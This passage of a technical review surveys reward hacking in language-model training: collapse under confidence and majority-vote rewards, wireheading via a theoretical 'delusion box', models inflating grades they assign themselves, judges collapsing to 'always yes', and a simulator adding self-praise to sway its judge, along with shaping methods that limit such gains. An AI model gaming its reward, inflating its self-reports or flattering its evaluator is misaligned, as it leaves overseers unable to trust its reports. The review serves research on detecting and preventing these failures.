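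After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of training on science questions. In both, the model could still solve the problem but had learned to ignore its result when giving a final answer. In one, it correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives its final answer as 0. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0.

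### Why sharpening doesn't fully explain the collapse

He and colleagues explain the collapse as sharpening that goes wrong when a model's confidence doesn't match correctness. But sharpening alone would leave accuracy near that of the initial majority votes, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. A model that answers 0 to nearly everything has abandoned many answers that initially had the most votes. The theorem in the previous section assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, so it doesn't apply to this kind of collapse.

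The explanation so far leaves out how training on one question affects the model's answers to others. Suppose a model is guessing on a hundred hard questions, and 0 is the wrong answer to all of them. Because 0 is a common answer in mathematics, it gets 8% of the votes on each question, while no other answer gets more than 5%. Then 0 wins the vote on all hundred, and every update makes it more likely. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from wrong votes usually cancel to a large extent, but these would add up. The model could then start answering 0 on questions it used to get right. This account is plausible, but no experiment described here traces the process step by step. It would explain why collapse comes sooner on harder problems, where votes are more scattered.

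Shafayat and colleagues argue that training should end with the model giving the same response to every question if that is easier to learn than solving the problems. A model whose sampled answers all agree on each question, but differ between questions, would earn the same reward but have far more to learn.

### Shorter text, longer text

The formulas in the previous section suggest how each reward should fail, and the experimental results mostly match. He et al. found that training on sequence probability made responses shorter and training on either of the two entropy rewards made them repetitive, as expected. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting got worse more gradually and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.

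Zhao and colleagues also found that training on the total log-probability made responses shrink rapidly, while dividing it by length made them too long. With an entropy reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up repeating the same character, whatever the question was.

Whether responses get longer or shorter can depend on the training settings as well as the reward formula. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, testing four confidence rewards, each averaged over the length of the text. In their main results, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 after 100 steps, compared with about 5,300 when the model was trained on test results. But in an appendix, with 16 rollouts per problem, three of the four rewards led to responses of around 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the same three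 led to short responses. The main results also used 16 rollouts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Confidence rewards produced real early gains here too. A model trained with a token-level entropy reward solved 16.6% of LiveCodeBench problems after 30 steps, while one trained on actual test results solved 15.4% after 100 steps. By then the confidence rewards had stopped helping, and after 200 steps the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3%.

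### Training on single problems

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing answers, He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 problems, 100 times per problem. The reward was the average log-probability. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token.

Training changed whether the model's answer was correct on only three problems, with two answers going from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in its existing answer. The outcome depended largely on whether the highest-reward rollout tended to be correct. On the problem where the model lost a correct answer, that rollout kept switching between right and wrong.

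In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on one of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. Both test answers went from wrong to right. Training on those two problems directly had already corrected both answers, and the model's confidence favoured the right answer on both from the beginning. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening can carry over from one problem to another, but not that the model learned from mistakes. Repeating it on problems where confidence favours a wrong answer would be more informative.

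### Small datasets and test-time training

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result for 32 and 512 every time.

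This is surprising because more data usually makes training more robust. But in 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times if there are 32 of them, and only about once if there are 16,384. With 32 problems, it can learn a separate unanimous answer to each. Once all the rollouts agree, their advantages are zero and training largely stops. With thousands of problems, the model can reach unanimity much more easily by giving the same answer to all of them.

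He and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the model overfits a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that its KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But both values are small, and a factor of two seems a modest difference between a stable run and a collapsed one.

Another experiment trained the model on 32 problems for which the initial majority vote was almost always wrong. The votes soon settled on wrong answers to all of them, yet accuracy on two competition tests still rose. This improvement can't have come from the answers the model was rewarded for. The model may have learned to present its answers better, or to give its most common answer more consistently on other questions where that answer was right.

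These results suggest using confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it is about to be tested on, without seeing the answers. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, and its accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and a different competition. Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training improved the model's majority votes.

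Results on code were less encouraging. Jin and colleagues trained a model on 279 LiveCodeBench problems and tested it on the same ones. It declined more slowly than with the larger training set, but its responses still became very short after about 70 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell from 16% to 10%. This is compatible with the findings of He and colleagues, since 279 lies between the 128 problems that were safe in their work and the 512 that weren't. But the two studies also used different rewards and models, so they don't establish 128 as a general safety limit.

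### Which models last longest

He et al. compared models from two families on the DAPO problems, using majority-vote rewards. They measured reward accuracy, which is how often the majority-vote reward matches the reward based on the answer key. It fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 for a version of the same model with extra training on worked solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, failed by step 40. A version trained to follow instructions lasted longer but also collapsed.

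*No Free Lunch* reports that base models benefit and instruction-following models don't. This seems to contradict the result above, but the two papers measure different things. A base model can improve a lot in 20 steps because it starts out answering badly, and collapse soon afterwards. An instruction-following model has less room to improve but may train for longer before collapsing. *No Free Lunch* attributes the base models' success to their high initial entropy, but in He and colleagues' experiments the base models had higher entropy and still collapsed sooner.

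A base model can also be too weak for this training to work. Llama-3.2-3B gave almost no correct answers before training, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't improve it with Intuitor. They did raise the instruction-following version's score on competition problems from 43.6% to 47.6%.

He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and propose it as a quick way to choose a model for training on known answers. Seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from training on known answers. The test used about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven, compared with 6.7 billion for training each of them fully.

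They say the test needs no answer key, but as defined it does, because reward accuracy compares the reward with the correct answers. A sudden jump in the reward or the KL divergence might serve as a substitute, since Shafayat and colleagues saw both at the point of collapse. The sample is also small, at seven models from three families, and part of the correlation may reflect differences between the families.

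The abstract makes the stronger claim that the timing of collapse depends on the model and not on engineering choices. But changing the batch size or the number of rollouts changed when the models collapsed, though their ranking stayed fairly stable. The timing also depends on the reward and the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lasted the longest of the Qwen models, but when Jin and colleagues trained it on code with confidence rewards, its responses collapsed within 100 steps.

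### Slowing the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest regularly testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best version. This requires someone to supply the answers, so the training is no longer entirely free of outside supervision.

A KL penalty also helps somewhat. Jin and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.005 to the self-certainty reward. Accuracy on code peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% at step 80. They compare this with 9.3% without the penalty, but that figure is from step 200, so it exaggerates the benefit. Response lengths allow a fairer comparison. They were about 1,460 tokens at step 80 with the penalty, and below 1,000 by step 90 without it. The penalty slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. When the reward was based on token-level entropy instead, the penalty made little difference to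 accuracy.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes a vote on a reworded version of each question. Under ordinary majority-vote training, the accuracy of the votes fell sharply in three Qwen models, but adding the reworded questions kept it stable. Rewording should expose an answer that depends on how the question is phrased. It doesn't protect against a model that answers 0 to everything, because that model also answers 0 to the reworded question.

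Confidence can also be used only as a warm-up. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for one pass and then on known answers for another. It scored 67.2% on competition problems, compared with 64.4% after two passes on known answers. In the code study, a model switched from self-certainty to test results after 50 steps scored 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using test results throughout. A model switched after 105 steps scored only 12.0%. The 40 steps that followed were too few to undo the damage from self-certainty, although models trained on two of the other confidence rewards recovered much better.

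### Combining two rewards

Joarder and colleagues argue that confidence and agreement rewards fail in opposite ways, so each should limit the damage from the other. Voting on answers doesn't take the reasoning into account, so a model can write random text before a standard answer and still be rewarded. A self-certainty reward penalises the random text. A short template with no answer can score high on self-certainty, but it gets no votes.

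The method standardises each of the two rewards separately within the group of rollouts before adding them, so that the one with the larger spread doesn't dominate. Standardising after adding lowered peak accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% to 69.4%. The method also uses KL-Cov, a KL penalty that applies only to the small share of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy (2% in some experiments).

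They tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the peak and final accuracy on GSM8K:

| Training reward | Peak | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Self-certainty | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty with KL-Cov | 72.6% | below 1% |
| Voting | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Both rewards | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Both rewards with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 64.9% |

The runs with voting alone and with self-certainty plus KL-Cov lasted 280 steps, and the others lasted 340. The peaks are so close that a study that stopped after 60 steps would have found little difference between the methods.

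Voting and self-certainty failed differently. With voting alone, responses became longer, entropy rose, and accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. With self-certainty alone, responses became short and almost completely predictable. Using both delayed the collapse until about step 240, when the model began producing short templates. The argument for combining the rewards has a gap, because a short, confident template that ends with the same answer to every question satisfies both.

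Adding KL-Cov worked much better than self-certainty alone. It prevented a collapse throughout the tests, which ran for 340 steps on the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, 240 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The larger Qwen2.5 models and the Qwen3 model kept at least 95% of their peak accuracy in mathematics, and the 7-billion-parameter model finished within a point of the same model trained on known answers.

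The evidence doesn't justify the phrase "collapse-free" in the title of Joarder and colleagues' paper, because a method that merely delayed collapse could have produced the same results. The most stable run of He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, and the model of Shafayat and colleagues was still improving at step 340. These comparisons are rough, since steps in different studies contain different amounts of data. Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and in their limitations section they claim resistance to collapse, "not universal immunity". Their smallest model had fallen 8 points from its peak by the end of its run.

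## When the agent grades itself

A confidence reward depends on a model's probabilities, which the model can influence only through training. In the extreme case, the agent states its own score, and that score becomes its training reward. The agent can then wirehead, or take control of the measurement of its reward, by simply writing a "1". Theorists analysed this problem in idealised agents before anyone tested it in language models.

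### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device called a delusion box between an agent and its world. The box applies a function to each observation the world produces, and the agent sees only the result. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the program that the box runs. The box stands for anything that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

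They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each one weighs every program that could be producing its observations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ in what gives them utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which is part of each observation | Yes, to show a reward of 1 |
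| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show them early |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to show a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

An agent first has to believe that the box exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives this a probability P, and would earn an average reward of r̄ in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

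P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.6, the threshold is 71%. The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because each extra step halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability above 1/128 is enough. The prediction-seeking agent has the dark-room problem without needing to find a dark room.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment edit the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box receives a reward of 1 whatever happens in the world, as long as its code stays unchanged. They argue that, under simplifying conditions, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

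### Why a knowledge-seeking agent might avoid the box

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments. If it uses the delusion box, it sees the output of a program it wrote itself, which carries no information about the world behind the box. It can learn that its world has a delusion box, but it needs real observations to determine which such world it is in.

Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect a version that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs.

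*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument also depends on the box being unable to produce random observations. The 2011 agent treats every possible environment as a deterministic program, so a stream of random bits looks to it like the output of a very long program, and every bit seems to reveal more of that program. If the delusion box had a random number generator, the agent could use it like a noisy TV that it can switch on whenever it wants more apparent information.

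*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the effect in a grid world with a noisy tile next to the starting square. Two agents that sought high-entropy observations stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third agent, rewarded for information gain, ignored it and explored normally. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had already shown that the third type of agent doesn't count noise as information.

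A knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because of its goal, so this resistance doesn't carry over to agents with other goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility functions, whereas designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in many kinds of agent. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent would write a summary on request only if doing so taught it something.

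### Why a false grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on an observation. For a summary, the intended reward is its quality and the implemented reward might be a reported grade. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that:

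- a manipulating action earns an expected reward of 1, whatever the true state
- every honest action earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is below 1
- the manipulating action is always available

An agent that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest return possible. An agent that takes one honest action and then does whatever is best earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

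advantage of manipulating now ≥ 1 − r_task

If honest work earns at most 0.6 per step and a false grade earns 1, the false grade is better by at least 0.4 at any discount factor. With γ = 0.9, for example, always giving false grades yields 10, one honest step followed by false grades yields at most 9.6, and always working honestly yields at most 6.

The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether they hold. The third assumption is the easiest to break. If each false grade had a 10% chance of ending all future reward, always giving false grades would be worth only about 5.3 at γ = 0.9. An agent that could earn 0.6 per step honestly would do better by staying honest, which would be worth 6. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find. A language model is likely to find this one, because it can write a high grade by chance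 on its first attempt.

### Testing whether payment inflates grades

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model answered and received a reward, and training made that answer more probable if the reward was above a running average.

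The experiment had three conditions. The last column gives the average grade minus the average accuracy on summaries:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Grade inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | – |
| Honest | Yes | External score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

The last two conditions use the same grading prompt, so the difference between them shows the effect of using the model's own grade as its reward. When Llama's grades on summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

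The reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence, but the accuracy measure may also contribute. "Accuracy" for summaries is a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score far below 1, so a model that gives it a grade of 0.75 isn't necessarily overrating it. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

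When its grades determined its reward, the model inflated them by only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is relatively more attractive on ambiguous tasks. A simpler explanation is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks.

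Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. A correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition, which counts against Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as additive sources of reward. Mistral may instead have kept the ability it started with, since once every grade is 1, no reward is above average and training has little effect on the answers. Before that point, training also reinforces whatever answer preceded a high grade, which could explain why Llama's summaries got worse.

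The study covers two fairly small models and one simple kind of manipulation. The designers also gave the models control of the score, so the experiment shows what happens when a model is trained with that control, not whether a model would seek it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developer deploys it.

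### Judging a written answer

In most self-grading systems, the model judges whether an answer is correct rather than giving it any score it likes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each question, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou had it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

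The judge accepted more wrong answers at least partly because they had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers given before training and 89% of those given afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later ones, so the effect wasn't limited to the original model.

When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a separate test, the judge solved 93% of these problems by itself, far more than the policy did without reasoning. This gap in ability comes from the experiment's design, and a model grading its own best work wouldn't have it. On programming problems, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model got most of its own solutions wrong, answering first made its judgements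 slightly less reliable.

### One network as writer and judge

In Zhou's experiment, training rewarded only the answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which training also changes the judge. A language model from Cohere follows instructions, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and the same network checks its responses against a list of requirements. The reward is based on the share of requirements it judges satisfied. If the judge were separate, the model could raise its reward only by writing responses the judge prefers, but because they share a network, an update can also make the judge approve of responses the model already writes.

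That is what appeared to happen, and Dash and colleagues call it "always-yes collapse". They measured real performance on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check:

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
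| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4% |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2% |

Using the frozen copy prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing. The safeguards were examples with known verdicts, recent responses on which repeated verdicts mostly agreed, and a penalty for saying "yes" to parts of a response that had failed overall. With known examples and a strong penalty, the score was 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and taking eight votes per requirement instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

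All these versions used the known examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other safeguards would work without them. The runs were also a quarter as long as the one that fell to 55.1%, so the safeguards may only have delayed a collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, concludes that stabilisers with no external signal delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. It also cites a study in which labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

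### Paying for an accurate grade

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reward a model for grading itself accurately instead of highly. The model writes a mathematical proof, then an analysis of its flaws and a grade s′. A separate verifier gives the proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the analysis a quality score m. If the format is correct, the reward is

r = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

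A worthless proof graded as perfect earns no reward, but it can earn 0.24 if the grade reflects its flaws. A correct proof with an accurate grade and a sound analysis earns 1. Writing a bad proof on purpose to grade it accurately earns less than writing a correct proof, which earns at least 0.76 even with the wrong grade.

Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, when it made many attempts at a problem and used its own grades to pick one, the verifier scored the chosen proofs well above the average attempt. Human experts judged that the final system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

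The system relies on the verifier to keep its grading accurate. The verifier first learned from proofs that experts had scored, but it isn't fully independent of the proof writer, which starts each round of training from the verifier's weights and may miss the same errors. In the last two rounds, an automated process also replaced the experts in labelling new proofs, although Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

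### Phasing a self-assessment in and out

*RetroAgent*'s model assesses each attempt after it ends, but an agent can also assess itself along the way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, present Self-Guide, in which a language model comments on its progress before each action. It labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative, and the label and a short reason help it choose what to do next. The labels also become an intrinsic reward:

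r = r_environment + λ · Σ (+0.1, 0 or −0.1 per step)

The weight λ is zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls back towards zero by step 80. During the first 40 steps, the comments influence the agent's actions but earn no reward.

The formula has no check on the labels. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an attempt can last 50 steps, an agent that labels every step positive and never finishes the task would earn 5 points at full weight. If success is worth 1 point, an agent that succeeds in ten steps and labels them all positive would earn 2. The schedule limits this incentive to about 40 training steps, and the final training steps reward the agent almost entirely for real success.

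Wang and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld, the WebShop shopping task and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The table shows success rates for their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward only | 72.7% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
| With self-guidance, unrewarded | 81.3% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| With self-guidance, rewarded on the schedule | 89.8% | 52.1% | 56.3% |

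Across all three models and tasks, unrewarded guidance raised success by an average of 8.2 points, and rewarding it added another 4.1. Most of the benefit came from having the agent assess its progress before acting, and when this step is unrewarded, the agent has no reason to inflate the labels.

The timing of the reward mattered a lot. With the full intrinsic reward from the start, success on WebShop was 39.7%, compared with 49.2% for unrewarded guidance. Starting the reward at step 15 or 25 was also worse than waiting until step 40. Leaving it on until the end gave 53.2%, compared with 56.3% for the full schedule. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result with the immediate reward to unreliable early self-assessments. Label inflation could have the same effect, and tracking the share of positive labels during training would help distinguish the two.

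The researchers also paired one fixed policy with guidance from different stages of training. Its success rate on WebShop was 18% with guidance from step 10, 25% from step 40 and 27% from step 80. This is evidence against severe inflation, because the guidance should have become less useful if the model had learned to call everything positive. But most of the improvement came before the labels earned any reward.

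A better assessor trained in advance didn't work as a substitute. Wang and colleagues trained the small model to assess stored attempts, using the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model. When they used the small model's assessments as a reward, training was unstable. They attribute this to a mismatch between the stored attempts and what the agent did as it learned.

### Self-praise aimed at another judge

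Even with a separate judge, a model can influence its score by praising itself in its output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes language models that simulate software environments, for example by predicting what a computer terminal would display after a command. During reinforcement learning, another language model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

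The Qwen team made three changes:

- For some examples, a program checks the prediction and gives it full marks or none. The judge's ratings and these checks count in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge requires an exact match for output that has only one correct form, such as the contents of a file, so praise there earns nothing.
- Software extracts the prediction from the model's response, so the judge never sees the reasoning that precedes it.

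The last change can't stop praise inside the prediction, where the team observed it. The program's check may also be too weak on its own. If the ratio applies to each example, failing the check loses 2.5 of 25 points, while praise that raises the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 gains 4.5. The exact-match rule therefore probably matters most for output with only one correct form.

The team also tried two other rewards. In one, a judge compared the prediction with one from the untrained model and chose the one closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, a judge tried to distinguish the prediction from real output. This hardly worked, because the judge can do little better than guess when the prediction is nearly perfect.

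The whole training process raised the smaller simulator's score on the team's own benchmark from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. These figures don't isolate the effect of the measures against self-praise, and the benchmark also relies on a language model as judge, although that judge is given the real output. Using the simulations to train other agents is a more independent test. An agent trained in the larger model's simulations improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one set of tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, it scored 66.7 and 47.8.

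## Reward designs that limit what manipulation can gain

An agent can gain by gaming its reward when it can undo a rewarded step without loss and repeat it, or when it produces the thing being scored. A designer can make the bonus cancel whenever the agent retraces its steps, or base the reward on something other than the agent's own output, such as the environment's response or an outside check.

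### A bonus that cancels

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of bonuses that led to unintended behaviour. A simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving towards a goal rode in small circles, earning the bonus on part of every lap without reaching the goal. A football robot with a bonus for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated, touching it repeatedly.

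Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solve this by charging the agent for going back. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9, and moving back gives −1. The return comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and the round trip is worth exactly 0. Staying in B forever gives −0.1 per step, which also adds up to −0.9 when discounted from the start. With a plain bonus of 1 for entering B, an agent that went back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of about 5.3.

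The same thing happens on any path. Each state along the way adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. After N steps, the total is

γᴺ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. The other term depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which action is best.

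If an episode ends after a few steps, the first term doesn't vanish. An agent whose episode ended at B would keep its 0.9, and might go there just to collect it. Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes with the standard repair, setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the task reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses therefore lack a guarantee that holds in every environment, though they may still be useful. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some readers take the theorem to rule out useful bonuses of any other form.

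### Bonuses that depend on history

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. Most intrinsic rewards also depend on what the agent has already seen.

Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to such rewards. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the bonuses as usual, then deducts their accumulated value on the last step of the episode. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 given two steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 1.23, which cancels the bonus after discounting. The bonuses therefore add nothing to the discounted return over the whole episode, but the agent takes time to learn this because the deduction comes late. Until then, the bonuses can still guide its exploration.

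The proof applies only to bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions. Prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but most forms of empowerment don't. The masking reward of Elmoznino and colleagues presumably doesn't either, since it depends on what the agent observes later in the episode.

A more general version, generalised reward matching, can deduct each bonus after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for the end. Forbes and colleagues tested both in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. The bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to a square within the episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting for one step next to the goal costs 0.005, but a second step on the same square earns 0.0125. The plain bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to dawdle:

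| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | did not converge | – |
| Deducted at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after ten steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after one step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

"Centred" means the algorithm first subtracts the average bonus. Without this subtraction, nearly every step earns some reward and the last step brings a large loss, so the agent can learn to avoid the goal, where the episode ends.

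With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, an agent loses 0.01 by waiting and gains at most 0.0025. As expected, the agent with the plain bonus then did almost as well as the others, taking 37.3 steps per episode.

None of the deductions changes the best policy, but the agent whose deduction came at the end still took 51 steps. The theorem applies only to the best policy, which the agent may not learn in training.

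### When the deduction grows too large

A late deduction has to be larger to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such large deductions ruined training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long. Agents with random network distillation and a deduction at the end of the episode never scored a point. Deducting the bonus after one step worked better, but still did worse than the bonus with no deduction.

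They also reduced the weight of the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents started well, got rapidly worse as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. In *CDE*, by contrast, the gains depended on phasing the bonus out. This may be because mathematics training scores every answer, while an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has little else to learn from once its bonus is gone.

Their new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where that bonus would reverse the agent's preference between actions. It relies on separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. Suppose the agent's current behaviour is worth 6 in task reward and 2 in bonuses, a total of 8. A detour would bring 5 in task reward, an immediate bonus of 3 and later bonuses worth 1.8, a total of 9.8. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 1.2, so the detour is worth slightly less than 8. It can also raise the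 bonus for an action that is better for the task.

These corrections depend on accurate estimates. An agent that has never found the treasure at the end of a detour will underestimate the detour's value, and the correction will then discourage it from looking. One version therefore phases the correction in during training. It beat the plain bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a p-value of 0.038, over 20 runs of each. This evidence is fairly weak because Forbes and colleagues tested three versions, but all three clearly beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policy. The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy that a small change would improve.

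### Potentials for what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to deducting every bonus at the end of an episode, because the information an agent has gathered still has value then. They treat the agent's whole history h as part of the state, which gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The bonus has the same form as before, but its potential φ(h) can measure how much the agent has learned.

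Over the agent's whole lifetime, the bonuses cancel as in the original theorem, so the best way of learning remains the best. This matters when researchers train the learning algorithm itself. In one experiment, an agent had ten pulls on two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers wanted to discourage it from switching too often, so they rewarded pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. When they added this bonus as a plain reward, the agent learned to stick with that machine even when it was the bad one. Using the bonus as a potential instead sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy.

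An ordinary agent doesn't plan its own learning, so Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result for it. If the potential is bounded and never falls, it can eventually rise only a little further. From then on, the bonuses can make a policy look only slightly better than it is. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

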